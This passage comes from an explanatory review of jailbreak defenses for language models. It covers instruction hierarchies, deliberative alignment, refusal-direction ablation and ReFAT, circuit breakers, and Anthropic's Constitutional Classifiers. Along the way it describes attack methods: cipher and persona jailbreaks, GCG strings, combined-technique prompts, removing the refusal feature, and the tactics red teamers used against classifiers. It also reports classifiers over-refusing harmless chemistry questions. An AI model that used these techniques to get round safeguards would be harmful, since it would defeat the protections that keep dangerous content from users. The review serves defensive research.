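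The comparison also can't separate the effect of language from the effect of dataset size, because the English-only set had 2,889 examples and the full set had 34,668. Both models had learned to refuse once before, so the retraining may have partly restored an old behavior, which could be easier than teaching a new one.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Llama model trained on this dataset in nine languages other than English, of which only Italian was among the twelve. Attack success rounded to zero. This may not be a sign of excellent generalization, because the dataset contains only harmful prompts, and the results for WildJailbreak show what can happen when a model is trained without harmless ones.

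### Teaching an order of priority

A developer can try to teach a model a rule that covers attacks nobody has listed, instead of adding more kinds of example. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The system message, in which a developer sets up an application, comes first, followed by the user's messages and then text from web pages or other tools.

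For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" across several levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranking one were absent, or to refuse if it could not. If a bakery's system message forbids the lemon cake recipe, a user's instruction to forget that rule should have no effect.

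Wallace and colleagues deliberately did not train on jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, or instructions planted in the output of tools other than a web browser. Robustness to these attacks still rose by up to 34%, and by more than 30% for jailbreaks, compared with a model that had similar training without the hierarchy.

It is less clear that the model resisted jailbreaks by applying the hierarchy. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which had the highest priority, so ignoring lower-ranking instructions would not have blocked them. The trained model also refused more harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak text. Both details suggest that it had learned to refuse prompts that look like attacks, which is more superficial than what the researchers wanted it to learn.

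OpenAI has since developed a more demanding version. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks simple enough for a short program to grade. A system message might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, or always to include the word "kiwi". An attacker model then writes a user message to make it break the rule, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it based on the result, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. The researchers excluded jailbreaks because a program can't reliably judge whether an answer is harmful.

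The training still carried over to harmful content. With a written safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior on a set of difficult conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Dangerous requests differ more from PINs and kiwis than Catalan does from Spanish. However, the result depends on the policy being in the system message, and the conversations resembled ordinary sensitive use more than determined attacks.

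Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. The tasks were of the same types as in training, so only the attacks were new. An attacker model trained specifically against the finished version also kept improving, which suggests that a persistent attacker could find remaining weaknesses.

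Some of the training tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message described as not confidential. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A similar trade-off appeared in WildJailbreak, which used a much older model and a different training method.

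### Reasoning from a written policy

The same company has also taught models the safety policy itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model trained on labeled examples has to reconstruct the policy behind the labels, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundary vague. The alternative requires a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The training has four stages:

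1. Developers train the model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. They give it prompts together with the relevant part of the policy, and record its reasoning and answers.
3. They remove the policy text from those records and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with rewards from another model that can consult the policy.

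In a published example, a user sends OpenAI's o1 model a request in ROT13 and asks for a plain-text answer. The model decodes the request, recognizes an attempt to evade the police, recalls the policy and refuses. Here the ability to read ROT13 helped the model refuse, whereas Wei and colleagues had expected it to make a model more vulnerable. This is only one example, though, and OpenAI gives no figures to support its claim of "strong generalization" to unfamiliar situations and doesn't say what the training left out.

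Other researchers have found evidence for the idea behind the method. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* describes a test in which they drew several answers to each unfamiliar attack from a model with ordinary refusal training, then selected the best. The more answers they drew, the better the model appeared to generalize. Picking the best of several answers always helps, but the result does show that the model could often produce a safe answer. The researchers infer that it had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it consistently. A later version, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, reports that training a model to reason from safety guidelines significantly improved its resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

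### Combining techniques that fail alone

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had both kinds of training, the instruction hierarchy and deliberative alignment. In April 2026, Shida, Imai and Kansa, in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), tested whether combining familiar techniques could defeat it, as combinations had defeated GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in 2023. They used three elements:

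- a table that contrasts good and bad responses, as if for teaching;
- an expert persona, such as a security specialist;
- a demand that the model rate its confidence in its own answer in a set format.

They prepared ten prompts in each of seven harmful categories, 70 in all. The results are counts of categories in which the attack succeeded.

| Elements | Categories | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
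| Table | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Table and persona | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Table and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The main comparison, 14.3% against 71.4%, is therefore one category against five. If the two attacks were equally effective, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten (by Fisher's exact test, treating the categories as independent). The paper also doesn't explain how many of a category's ten prompts had to work for the category to count.

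Another gap in the design is that Shida and colleagues report a separate result only for the table, though they describe all three elements as weak on their own. The self-rating appears in every combination that succeeded in at least three categories, and adding the persona to the other two elements gained nothing. The self-rating may be a strong attack by itself, in which case the experiment would provide little evidence about combinations.

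Their explanation is that several simultaneous tasks overload the reasoning the model uses to keep track of its rules, and that safety training covered the elements separately but not together. The experiment measured neither the overload nor what the training covered. Competing objectives could explain the result equally well, because requiring a fixed format pushes the model to fill it in, much as prefix injection does.

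Still, the result is plausible given how the same model handles standard jailbreaks. When Neuwinger and colleagues put harmful requests into ten well-known jailbreak templates, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time. It also refused 56.0% of harmless requests in such templates, so it may have been reacting to the templates themselves. A model that relies on recognizing templates could easily miss an arrangement it hasn't seen.

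### Why a list of combinations cannot be complete

The number of ways to choose k techniques from a list of n is

n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

Ten techniques can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 triples. A developer who wants 100 training examples of each technique needs 1,000, but 100 of each pair would take another 4,500, and 100 of each triple another 12,000. An eleventh technique adds ten new pairs and 45 new triples. An attacker needs only one combination that works, though many would be pointless, such as two ciphers that cancel out.

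Training data cannot cover every combination of tactics in a realistic catalogue. The 5,688 groups of tactics in *WildTeaming at Scale* form about 16 million pairs and 31 billion triples. Even if each of WildJailbreak's 82,728 disguised harmful prompts used seven tactics and no combination repeated, the prompts would contain only about 11% of the pairs and less than 0.01% of the triples. Yet training on them sharply reduced the success of new attacks made by the same method. Most of those attacks must have used combinations absent from the training data, so the model evidently learned something more general than a list of combinations.

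*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why this could work. The researchers find that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of "adversarial skills", and that a compact dictionary of these skills can account for attacks not used to build it. They train on varied combinations of skills from the dictionary and report strong generalization to unseen jailbreaks. If they are right, training has to cover the skills but only a sample of their combinations. A jailbreak that relies on a skill missing from the dictionary could still get through.

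## Defenses based on what jailbreaks do inside the model

Training on a dictionary of skills still requires someone to find out what jailbreak prompts contain. A developer could avoid that work if every jailbreak changed the same thing inside the model. The developer could then protect that one weak point against both the retired baker and the Base64 prompts, without listing the kinds of prompt that exploit it. Since 2024, researchers have looked for such a weak point in open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect.

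### Activations and the refusal feature

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A direction is another list of the same length. Researchers have found that some directions correspond to recognizable properties of the text, such as sentiment. The amount of an activation that lies along one of these directions shows how strongly the property is present.

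*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction of this kind for refusal. It is a difference between two averages:

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Researchers often call r the refusal feature. To remove it from an activation h, they first scale r to a length of 1, which gives u, and then calculate

h′ = h − (h · u) u

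where h · u is the amount of the feature in h. Suppose the activations of the cake-refusing model had only two numbers, and the refusal feature was the first of them, so that u = (1, 0). If a request for lemon cake produced the activation (6, 3), then h · u would be 6, and removing the feature would leave (0, 3). The second number, which might record that the text is about baking, would stay the same.

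Removing the refusal feature at every layer effectively stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A user in a chat window can't edit activations, but a jailbreak prompt might weaken the feature indirectly.

### Correcting one jailbreak with another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether different jailbreaks have a common internal effect. They used 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, mostly taken from Wei and colleagues, on four chat models that are now obsolete. Their method had three steps:

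1. For one type of jailbreak, they ran each request with and without the jailbreak and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, in a middle layer.
2. They averaged the differences to get a "jailbreak vector" for that type.
3. They took prompts of various types that had already succeeded, and subtracted the vector from the activations while the model answered.

Every test prompt had already succeeded as a jailbreak, so the success rate without correction is 100%. The table gives the average success rate after correction with a selection of vectors. The study made no GCG vector for MPT 7B, because GCG rarely worked on that model.

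| Source of the correction | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (role play) | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Refusal suppression | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Wikipedia article with a title | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| GCG (nonsense text found by search) | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Random vector of the same size | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

The correction derived from GCG's unreadable strings stopped every jailbreak in the test, including those written in ordinary English. Corrections also transferred between jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives and those that exploit mismatched generalization. The random vector stopped far fewer attacks, sometimes only by garbling the answer.

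This is good evidence that the jailbreaks in the study have something in common. However, Ball and colleagues left out Base64, ROT13 and multi-turn attacks, so the study provides little evidence about the disguises that look least like ordinary prompts. Ciphers may well be different. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tried 33 attacks on 20 models and found that persona jailbreaks carried over from one model to others far more often than ciphers did.

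The correction may also work by making the model more inclined to refuse in general, which would stop a jailbreak however it operated. The expanded version of the study, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), includes a test of this. On most of the models, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from a "harmfulness" direction, calculated in much the same way as the refusal feature. Subtracting a jailbreak vector therefore made a prompt register as more harmful. When the researchers removed the harmfulness part from the vectors, the corrections became much weaker on two models. The jailbreaks' success rate rose from 2.3% to 48.0% on Vicuna 13B and from 0.1% to 29.6% on Qwen. On MPT it rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, so the correction worked mainly in some other way on that model.

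The corrections worked best on Qwen, but they also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by 16 percentage points. The other models lost at most five. Without a count of how many harmless requests the models refused, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from undoing the jailbreaks and how much from making the models more likely to refuse any request.

### A shared effect without a shared cause

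Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, restoring only what the attack removed. They studied Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B under four attacks: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of handwritten templates. All four shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature. When the researchers reset the feature to its average value for the same requests without a jailbreak, and left the rest of the activation alone, nearly all the attacks failed and the models' answers did not get noticeably worse. Lowering the refusal feature therefore seems to be necessary for these attacks to succeed.

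Yu and colleagues call this a universal mechanism, which overstates the evidence. The refusal feature is defined as what separates prompts the model usually refuses from prompts it usually answers. Almost any prompt that gets an answer should look more like the second group by the time the model starts to write, so a low refusal feature partly redescribes a successful jailbreak without explaining how the prompt lowered the feature.

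In the cake example, the baker might lower the feature through competing objectives and the Base64 might lower it through mismatched generalization. If a developer could hold the feature in place, both attacks would fail, but removing the causes of its fall would still mean fixing two different problems.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, to predict which prompts would succeed. On attack methods included in their training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models, and more than 80% on three. When the researchers held out one of the ten most successful attacks, average accuracy on it was typically below 70%,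 and many probes did worse than guessing. Shortcut learning could also explain part of the drop, because some methods succeed much more often than others and a probe can score well by recognizing the method.

The two sets of results are compatible because Kirch and colleagues looked for what makes a prompt succeed, while Yu and colleagues measured what changes inside the model when one does. That change may have more than one part. *Minionese* (2026) reviews later work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

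The effects of an attack can also vary between models. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) disguised requests in nine ways and compared the likely openings of each model's answers before and after. On Gemma 4, 75.6% of the high-risk openings were not among the 100 most likely for the plain request. On Qwen 3.8, 56.7% of the high-risk openings became risky only in the context of the attack. The researchers don't present these output patterns as causes, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying findings from the 2024 models to current ones.

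### Training a model to refuse without the feature

Yu and colleagues used their finding to design a form of adversarial training called ReFAT. Instead of collecting jailbreak prompts, as developers do when they train on text, they simulate the effect of a jailbreak by removing the refusal feature:

1. Every four training steps, they recalculate the feature from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because it changes as the model learns.
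2. For some of the harmful requests, they remove the feature at every layer and train the model to refuse anyway.
3. They train the model to refuse the other harmful requests, and to answer harmless ones, with the feature intact.

The model has to learn to refuse on some other basis. The edits to its activations happen only during training, so it runs at normal speed afterward. The training set contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless questions that look risky.

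The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same examples to show the effect of the removal. The last column gives the share of questions the model answered from a set of 100 that look risky but are harmless.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten templates | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 97.2% |
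| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 96.4% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 89.2% |
| Refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 88.4% |
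| ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 88.7% |

Removing the feature during training helped a great deal against GCG and PAIR. It helped less against handwritten templates, and not at all on Gemma. General knowledge scores changed by less than one point on every model.

Less specific methods did about as well as ReFAT on some attacks, so these results don't show that the refusal feature is the right target. Latent adversarial training, which searches for whatever disturbance of the activations is most harmful, cut GCG's success rate on Llama to 9.1%, lower than ReFAT did. ReFAT's clearer advantage is that it needs about a tenth as much computation, because it calculates the disturbance directly instead of searching for it.

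The results on harmless questions are probably too optimistic, because the 150 risky-looking questions in the training set came from the same benchmark as the test. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) tested ReFAT on another model against an attacker who had access to the weights and could choose which directions to remove. ReFAT preserved the model's refusal of harmful requests better than the study's main alternative did, but the model also refused between 18.2% and 26.4% of harmless requests.

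Yu and colleagues also show some GCG prompts that still worked on the trained Llama. One led the model to answer in Italian, and another in very casual English. They had calculated the refusal feature from prompts in standard English, and they suggest using more varied ones. This applies the remedy for mismatched generalization to the prompts that define the feature, so the developer still has to consider which forms a request can take.

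Another possible weakness is that the model learns to depend on a new feature, which attackers can then suppress. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore repeat the process. They find a refusal direction, train the model to refuse without it, find the direction the model now uses, and train again with both removed. This is meant to give the model several independent grounds for refusal, so that a jailbreak has to suppress them all. Across six attacks, four of which were also used in the ReFAT tests, the average success rate was 1.6%, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts.

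### Simulating jailbreaks nobody has written

ReFAT simulates one internal effect, which researchers found by studying existing attacks. The method in *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) simulates many effects without using jailbreak examples. It starts from the activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses, and searches for directions that would greatly change the model's later processing in varied ways. Adding one of these directions to an activation simulates the effect of a jailbreak. A small network then learns to push the altered activations back toward refusal and to leave those from harmless requests alone. The search and the network are trained against each other, so the search keeps moving to the directions the network handles worst. The chat model stays the same, and the network adjusts its activations as it runs.

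At the ICML conference in 2026, *Steering Beyond the Support* reported attack success rates mostly below 5% on three models for six well-known families of attack, none of which was in the defense's training data. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate fell from 59.7% to 5.3%. In the same paper, a similar defense trained on only some of the families let through more than 30% of attacks from the others. Unlike the rapid response experiment, the paper included a real test on unseen families, though the researchers who designed the defense were already familiar with them.

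An attacker who adapts to the defense does somewhat better. On Mistral, optimizing GCG against the defended model raised the attack's success rate from 7.1% to 12.6%, and an attack designed to evade the steering reached 15.5%. The defense also blocked 16% to 23% of harmless requests that look harmful, which would be a serious drawback in a general-purpose product.

The researchers acknowledge that adding directions to the activations of plain requests may never reproduce what Base64 or another cipher does. Ball and colleagues also left ciphers out of their study, and languages were a weak point for ReFAT. The claim that an internal defense works regardless of attack type therefore has the least support for mismatched-generalization attacks.

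### The record of representation rerouting

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced representation rerouting, an earlier defense with much the same promise. It trains a model so that the internal states leading to a harmful answer turn into something useless. If the cake-refusing model started to write the recipe, its activations would shift away from baking and the answer would become incoherent. The method targets the harmful output rather than the prompt, so in principle the disguise shouldn't matter. The paper presents this as an alternative to "countering specific attacks".

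Peng and colleagues cited representation rerouting as their example of a strong defense that attackers publicly broke within hours of its release. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached a 100% success rate with an attack that had succeeded 15.7% of the time on one model and 9.6% on another in the original tests. Their attack changes the numbers that represent the input. This requires access to the model's weights, so the attack's success doesn't show what a chat user could do.

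In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later tested twelve defenses, using attacks tuned to each one and large computing budgets. Their attacks also reached a 100% success rate against representation rerouting on a standard set of harmful requests, and more than 90% against most of the other defenses. For most of the twelve, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with fixed prompts or general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defense.

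Representation rerouting failed once attackers adapted to it, even though its original tests were varied. According to a comparison in *INSEP* (2026), those tests covered eight kinds of attack, including multilingual prompts and direct manipulation of activations, while the original ReFAT tests covered five. ReFAT's low attack success rates are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than representation rerouting's original rates were.

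## The first Constitutional Classifiers, trained on synthetic attack data

Representation rerouting was meant to disrupt a harmful answer inside the model, before the model could write it. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate classifier read the answer on its way to the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built such classifiers from written rules about content and from training data that language models generated.

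The researchers chose classifiers partly because, in preliminary experiments, the effects of fine-tuning a chat model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to other settings, for instance from text to code. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a similar experience. Small add-ons to a model, trained on known jailbreaks, generalized poorly to unseen ones, so that paper's researchers switched to synthetic examples based on written principles.

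### Defining harm and enforcing the definition

A safeguard can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it doesn't enforce the definition. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested enforcement alone by forbidding the word "purple", which takes no judgment to recognize. They fine-tuned three small chat models to avoid the word, and the best versions did so on every ordinary test question. When the researchers added nonsense text found by GCG, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Adversarial training on ten of these strings gave complete protection against ten new ones. But against strings optimized for the retrained models, those models avoided the word only 0% to 8.7% of the time.

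A filter that searches each answer for the word "purple" would stop all of these attacks, regardless of the prompt. No test this simple can detect real harm, so a developer who filters answers still has to define the forbidden content well.

Defending against jailbreaks is difficult even on a single narrow topic. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from giving bomb-making instructions, and found at least one attack that defeated each defense they tested, including safety training, adversarial training and several classifiers. One classifier, GPT-4o with written instructions, resisted most of the attacks they tried on it but failed completely when the attacker had the chat model format its answer to mislead the classifier. The researchers conclude that greater capability brings new vulnerabilities. This complicates the argument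 for safety-capability parity, because a monitor that is better at following instructions may also follow an attacker's instructions.

### From written rules to training data

Anthropic calls its list of rules a constitution. The published example, about chemical weapons, has a forbidden list and a much longer allowed list. The forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading controls on their purchase. The allowed list includes everyday chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, and unrelated subjects like gardening. It also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content.

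Several allowed topics, such as scaling up production in agriculture and developing "release systems" for a computer program, reuse words from the forbidden list. This overlap should make it harder for the classifier to succeed by learning keywords.

The rest of the process runs as follows:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes questions for the categories in the constitution.
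2. The helpful-only model writes harmful and harmless answers to those questions. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Automatic transformations change the form of the questions and answers but keep their meaning. They include translation, paraphrase, new system messages, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these.
4. In automated red teaming, a helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks. For a long conversation, it writes an outline first and then fills it in.
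5. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors.
6. They fine-tune one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

Attacks from automated red teaming, together with a matching number of harmless questions on the same subjects, made up less than 2% of the training examples. Many generated attacks drifted from the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with the helpful-only model's answer to the original question. The imitations that Peng and colleagues generated had a similar fault.

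Another weakness of synthetic attack data is that a classifier may learn to recognize machine writing instead of learning the policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight classifier built on the same principle, attributes this risk to generated prompts looking too clean. Its developers generate harmful and harmless prompts in pairs and model both on the style of realistic requests. Anthropic's process partly protects against the problem because a language model writes both the harmful and the harmless examples. But the pool from contractors was entirely harmless, so a classifier could have learned to associate human writing with harmless content. Tests with human attackers are the best way to check whether it did.

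### How the three classifications fit together

Suppose the constitution for the cake-refusing model forbids lemon cake recipes and allows bread recipes. The process would generate a request for a lemon cake recipe and rewrite it in Welsh, in Base64 and in the voice of a retired baker. Every version would keep the label "harmful". Requests for bread recipes would go through the same transformations and keep the label "harmless".

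The content category therefore determines the label, and pattern-level categories add variety to the training data, much as the catalogue of tactics did for WildJailbreak. Mismatched generalization also suggests covering many forms of each request as a remedy, but here the remedy is applied to a classifier instead of the chat model. The output classifier adds protection that doesn't depend on anyone listing patterns, because it reads only the answer.

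An attacker can still ask for the answer in disguise, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the code conceals. The classifier's written instructions also tell it to flag text that is too obscure to understand. One example of a disguise in the instructions is a cake recipe in which the cake obviously stands for a chemical weapon. In effect, Anthropic rejected the parity argument's assumption that a monitor lets through what it can't read, and accepted that the classifier would block some harmless uses of ciphers.

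The harmless half of the constitution matters as much as the forbidden half. Adding synthetic harmless examples to the contractors' pool improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. These examples help because the researchers set each threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests below a limit. A classifier that often mistakes harmless requests for forbidden ones needs a lenient threshold to stay below that limit, and this lets more attacks through.

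### Stopping an answer partway

Chat products usually show an answer as the model writes it, so an output classifier that waited for the end would act too late or delay everything. Anthropic's classifier gives a new score after every token and stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. To train it, Sharma and colleagues minimize

L = λ · L_NTP(t₁, …, t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

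where

- t₁, …, t_T are the tokens of the answer, and T is their number;
- y is the label for the complete answer, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless;
- p_k is the classifier's estimate, after reading the first k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful;
- L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log p_k for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one, as in the loss for a guard model;
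- L_NTP is the ordinary pretraining loss for predicting the next token, which helps to keep the model from overfitting to the classification task;
- λ sets the weight of that second task.

Summing the loss over tokens trains the classifier to predict the label of the whole answer from each partial answer. A lemon cake recipe labeled harmful might begin by telling the reader to heat the oven, as a bread recipe would. If the classifier puts the probability of harm at 0.5 at a token in that opening, the token adds about 0.69 to the loss. If the probability rises to 0.95 when the recipe calls for lemon zest, the token there adds only about 0.05. The total loss is therefore lower when the classifier becomes confident as early as the text justifies.

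The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then influences the update. Sharma and colleagues therefore move gradually from one to the other:

p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s₁, …, s_k)

Here s_k is the score at token k, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

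The simpler input classifier reads the conversation inside a template that describes the task, then classifies the dialogue as harmful or not by predicting the next words. Next-word prediction was more accurate for both classifiers, but Anthropic accepted some loss of accuracy in the output classifier because scoring each token made it easier to stop answers partway.

An answer can reveal harmful content before the classifier stops it. The later of the two systems described below blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. Sharma and colleagues cut each answer stopped by the output classifier at the point where its score passed the threshold. A language model judged 117 of the resulting fragments, or 1.17% of all attempts, to be already harmful. The main success rate excludes these because it counts a blocked answer as if the user had seen none of it.

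### Two systems with different results

The paper's abstract reports thousands of hours of red teaming and a very small increase in refusals. Those results come from different systems.

| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
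| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Automated red-teaming data | Included | Left out |
| Main test | People who could adapt their attacks | A fixed set of generated attacks |
| Standard for success | Half the detail of an unguarded answer, on all ten questions | About a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, on one question |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attempts succeeded |
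| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than with no classifiers |

The later system left out automated red teaming because the harmless questions that accompanied the attacks were too close to the forbidden categories and confused the training. It also used a longer list of allowed topics, more training data and more transformations.

### The prototype and 183 red teamers

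Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programs that reward outsiders for finding security flaws. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the paper, participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The largest reward was $15,000.

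Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours. The researchers told participants how the system worked and which answers in a first submission had passed, and usually allowed one resubmission, so the exercise tested the system against adaptive attacks.

Participants submitted 113 reports. No report obtained all ten answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports reached that standard on more than six questions, but none matched the full detail of an unguarded answer on more than five. The most successful participant reached full detail on six questions across several reports. One report had seemed to succeed on all ten, but a software error outside the classifier had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier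 flagged an answer.

None of the successful attacks used established universal jailbreaks, such as prompts filled with many examples of a model complying. Participants did better by making the question less specific. In the cake example, they might ask how to flavor a sponge with citrus and hope that the reply included some of the right steps. Others asked for very long answers, likely to mention many of the details the grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers scored well without being useful, because they lacked the context a person would need to act on them. Even so, these attacks exploit the predicted weakness of a content classifier, which is least reliable on content close to the boundary of its rules.

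Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a weapon requires many correct steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model:

chance of completing N steps = pᴺ

The researchers assume that someone using an unguarded model completes each step with probability p = 0.95. They assume that the guarded model gives detailed answers for 60% of the steps and partial answers, with a success rate of 0.5, for the other 40%, so p = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The researchers present this only as an illustration. Real steps aren't independent, and someone who makes a mistake can often ask another question and recover.

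The refusal rate weakens the result considerably. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and almost all of that traffic was presumably harmless. If each of ten ordinary questions had an independent 44% chance of refusal, all ten would get through only 0.3% of the time. This isn't an estimate of attackers' chances, since they could rephrase and retry, but it shows how much a very strict filter can block without recognizing attacks well. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher who took part, said in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025) that the system often refused basic, innocent questions about biology and chemistry.

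Replaying a random 10% of the participants' prompts gives a rough idea of what each part of the system contributed. The attack success rate was about 16% for a helpful-only model and 14% for the ordinary, safety-trained Claude. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the filter.

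Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved training method to the prototype's constitution. The resulting classifiers let fewer of the recorded attacks through and refused only about 1.74% of traffic. This suggests the prototype didn't need to be so strict. But nobody had designed those attacks to beat the improved classifiers, so the result doesn't establish that these classifiers would have held up over the same two months.

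### Refusals by the later system

The classifiers reduced the success rate of the generated attacks against the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. They also increased computation by 23.7%.

Few people ask about chemistry, so an average over all traffic doesn't show how often the classifiers block those who do. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the chat model refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a test written for people with graduate training. A classifier that barely affects most users could therefore be a serious nuisance for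 a professional chemist.

### How new the held-out attacks were

The attacks in the automated test were all attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues disguised the questions by combining individual techniques from published jailbreaks, Anthropic's own red teaming, and text changes such as ciphers and translation. They removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Some techniques overlapped with the transformations used in training, so the researchers also built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts using techniques absent from those transformations. This set included entirely new jailbreaks and attacks designed to get around classifiers.

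It is unclear whether the 4.4% figure refers to these attempts alone. Sharma and colleagues describe the attacks behind it as held out. Anthropic's post counts 10,000 prompts, more than 5,681, and says they included many of the most effective known attacks. If the figure mixes familiar and unfamiliar techniques, the success rate on unfamiliar ones could be higher or lower than 4.4%.

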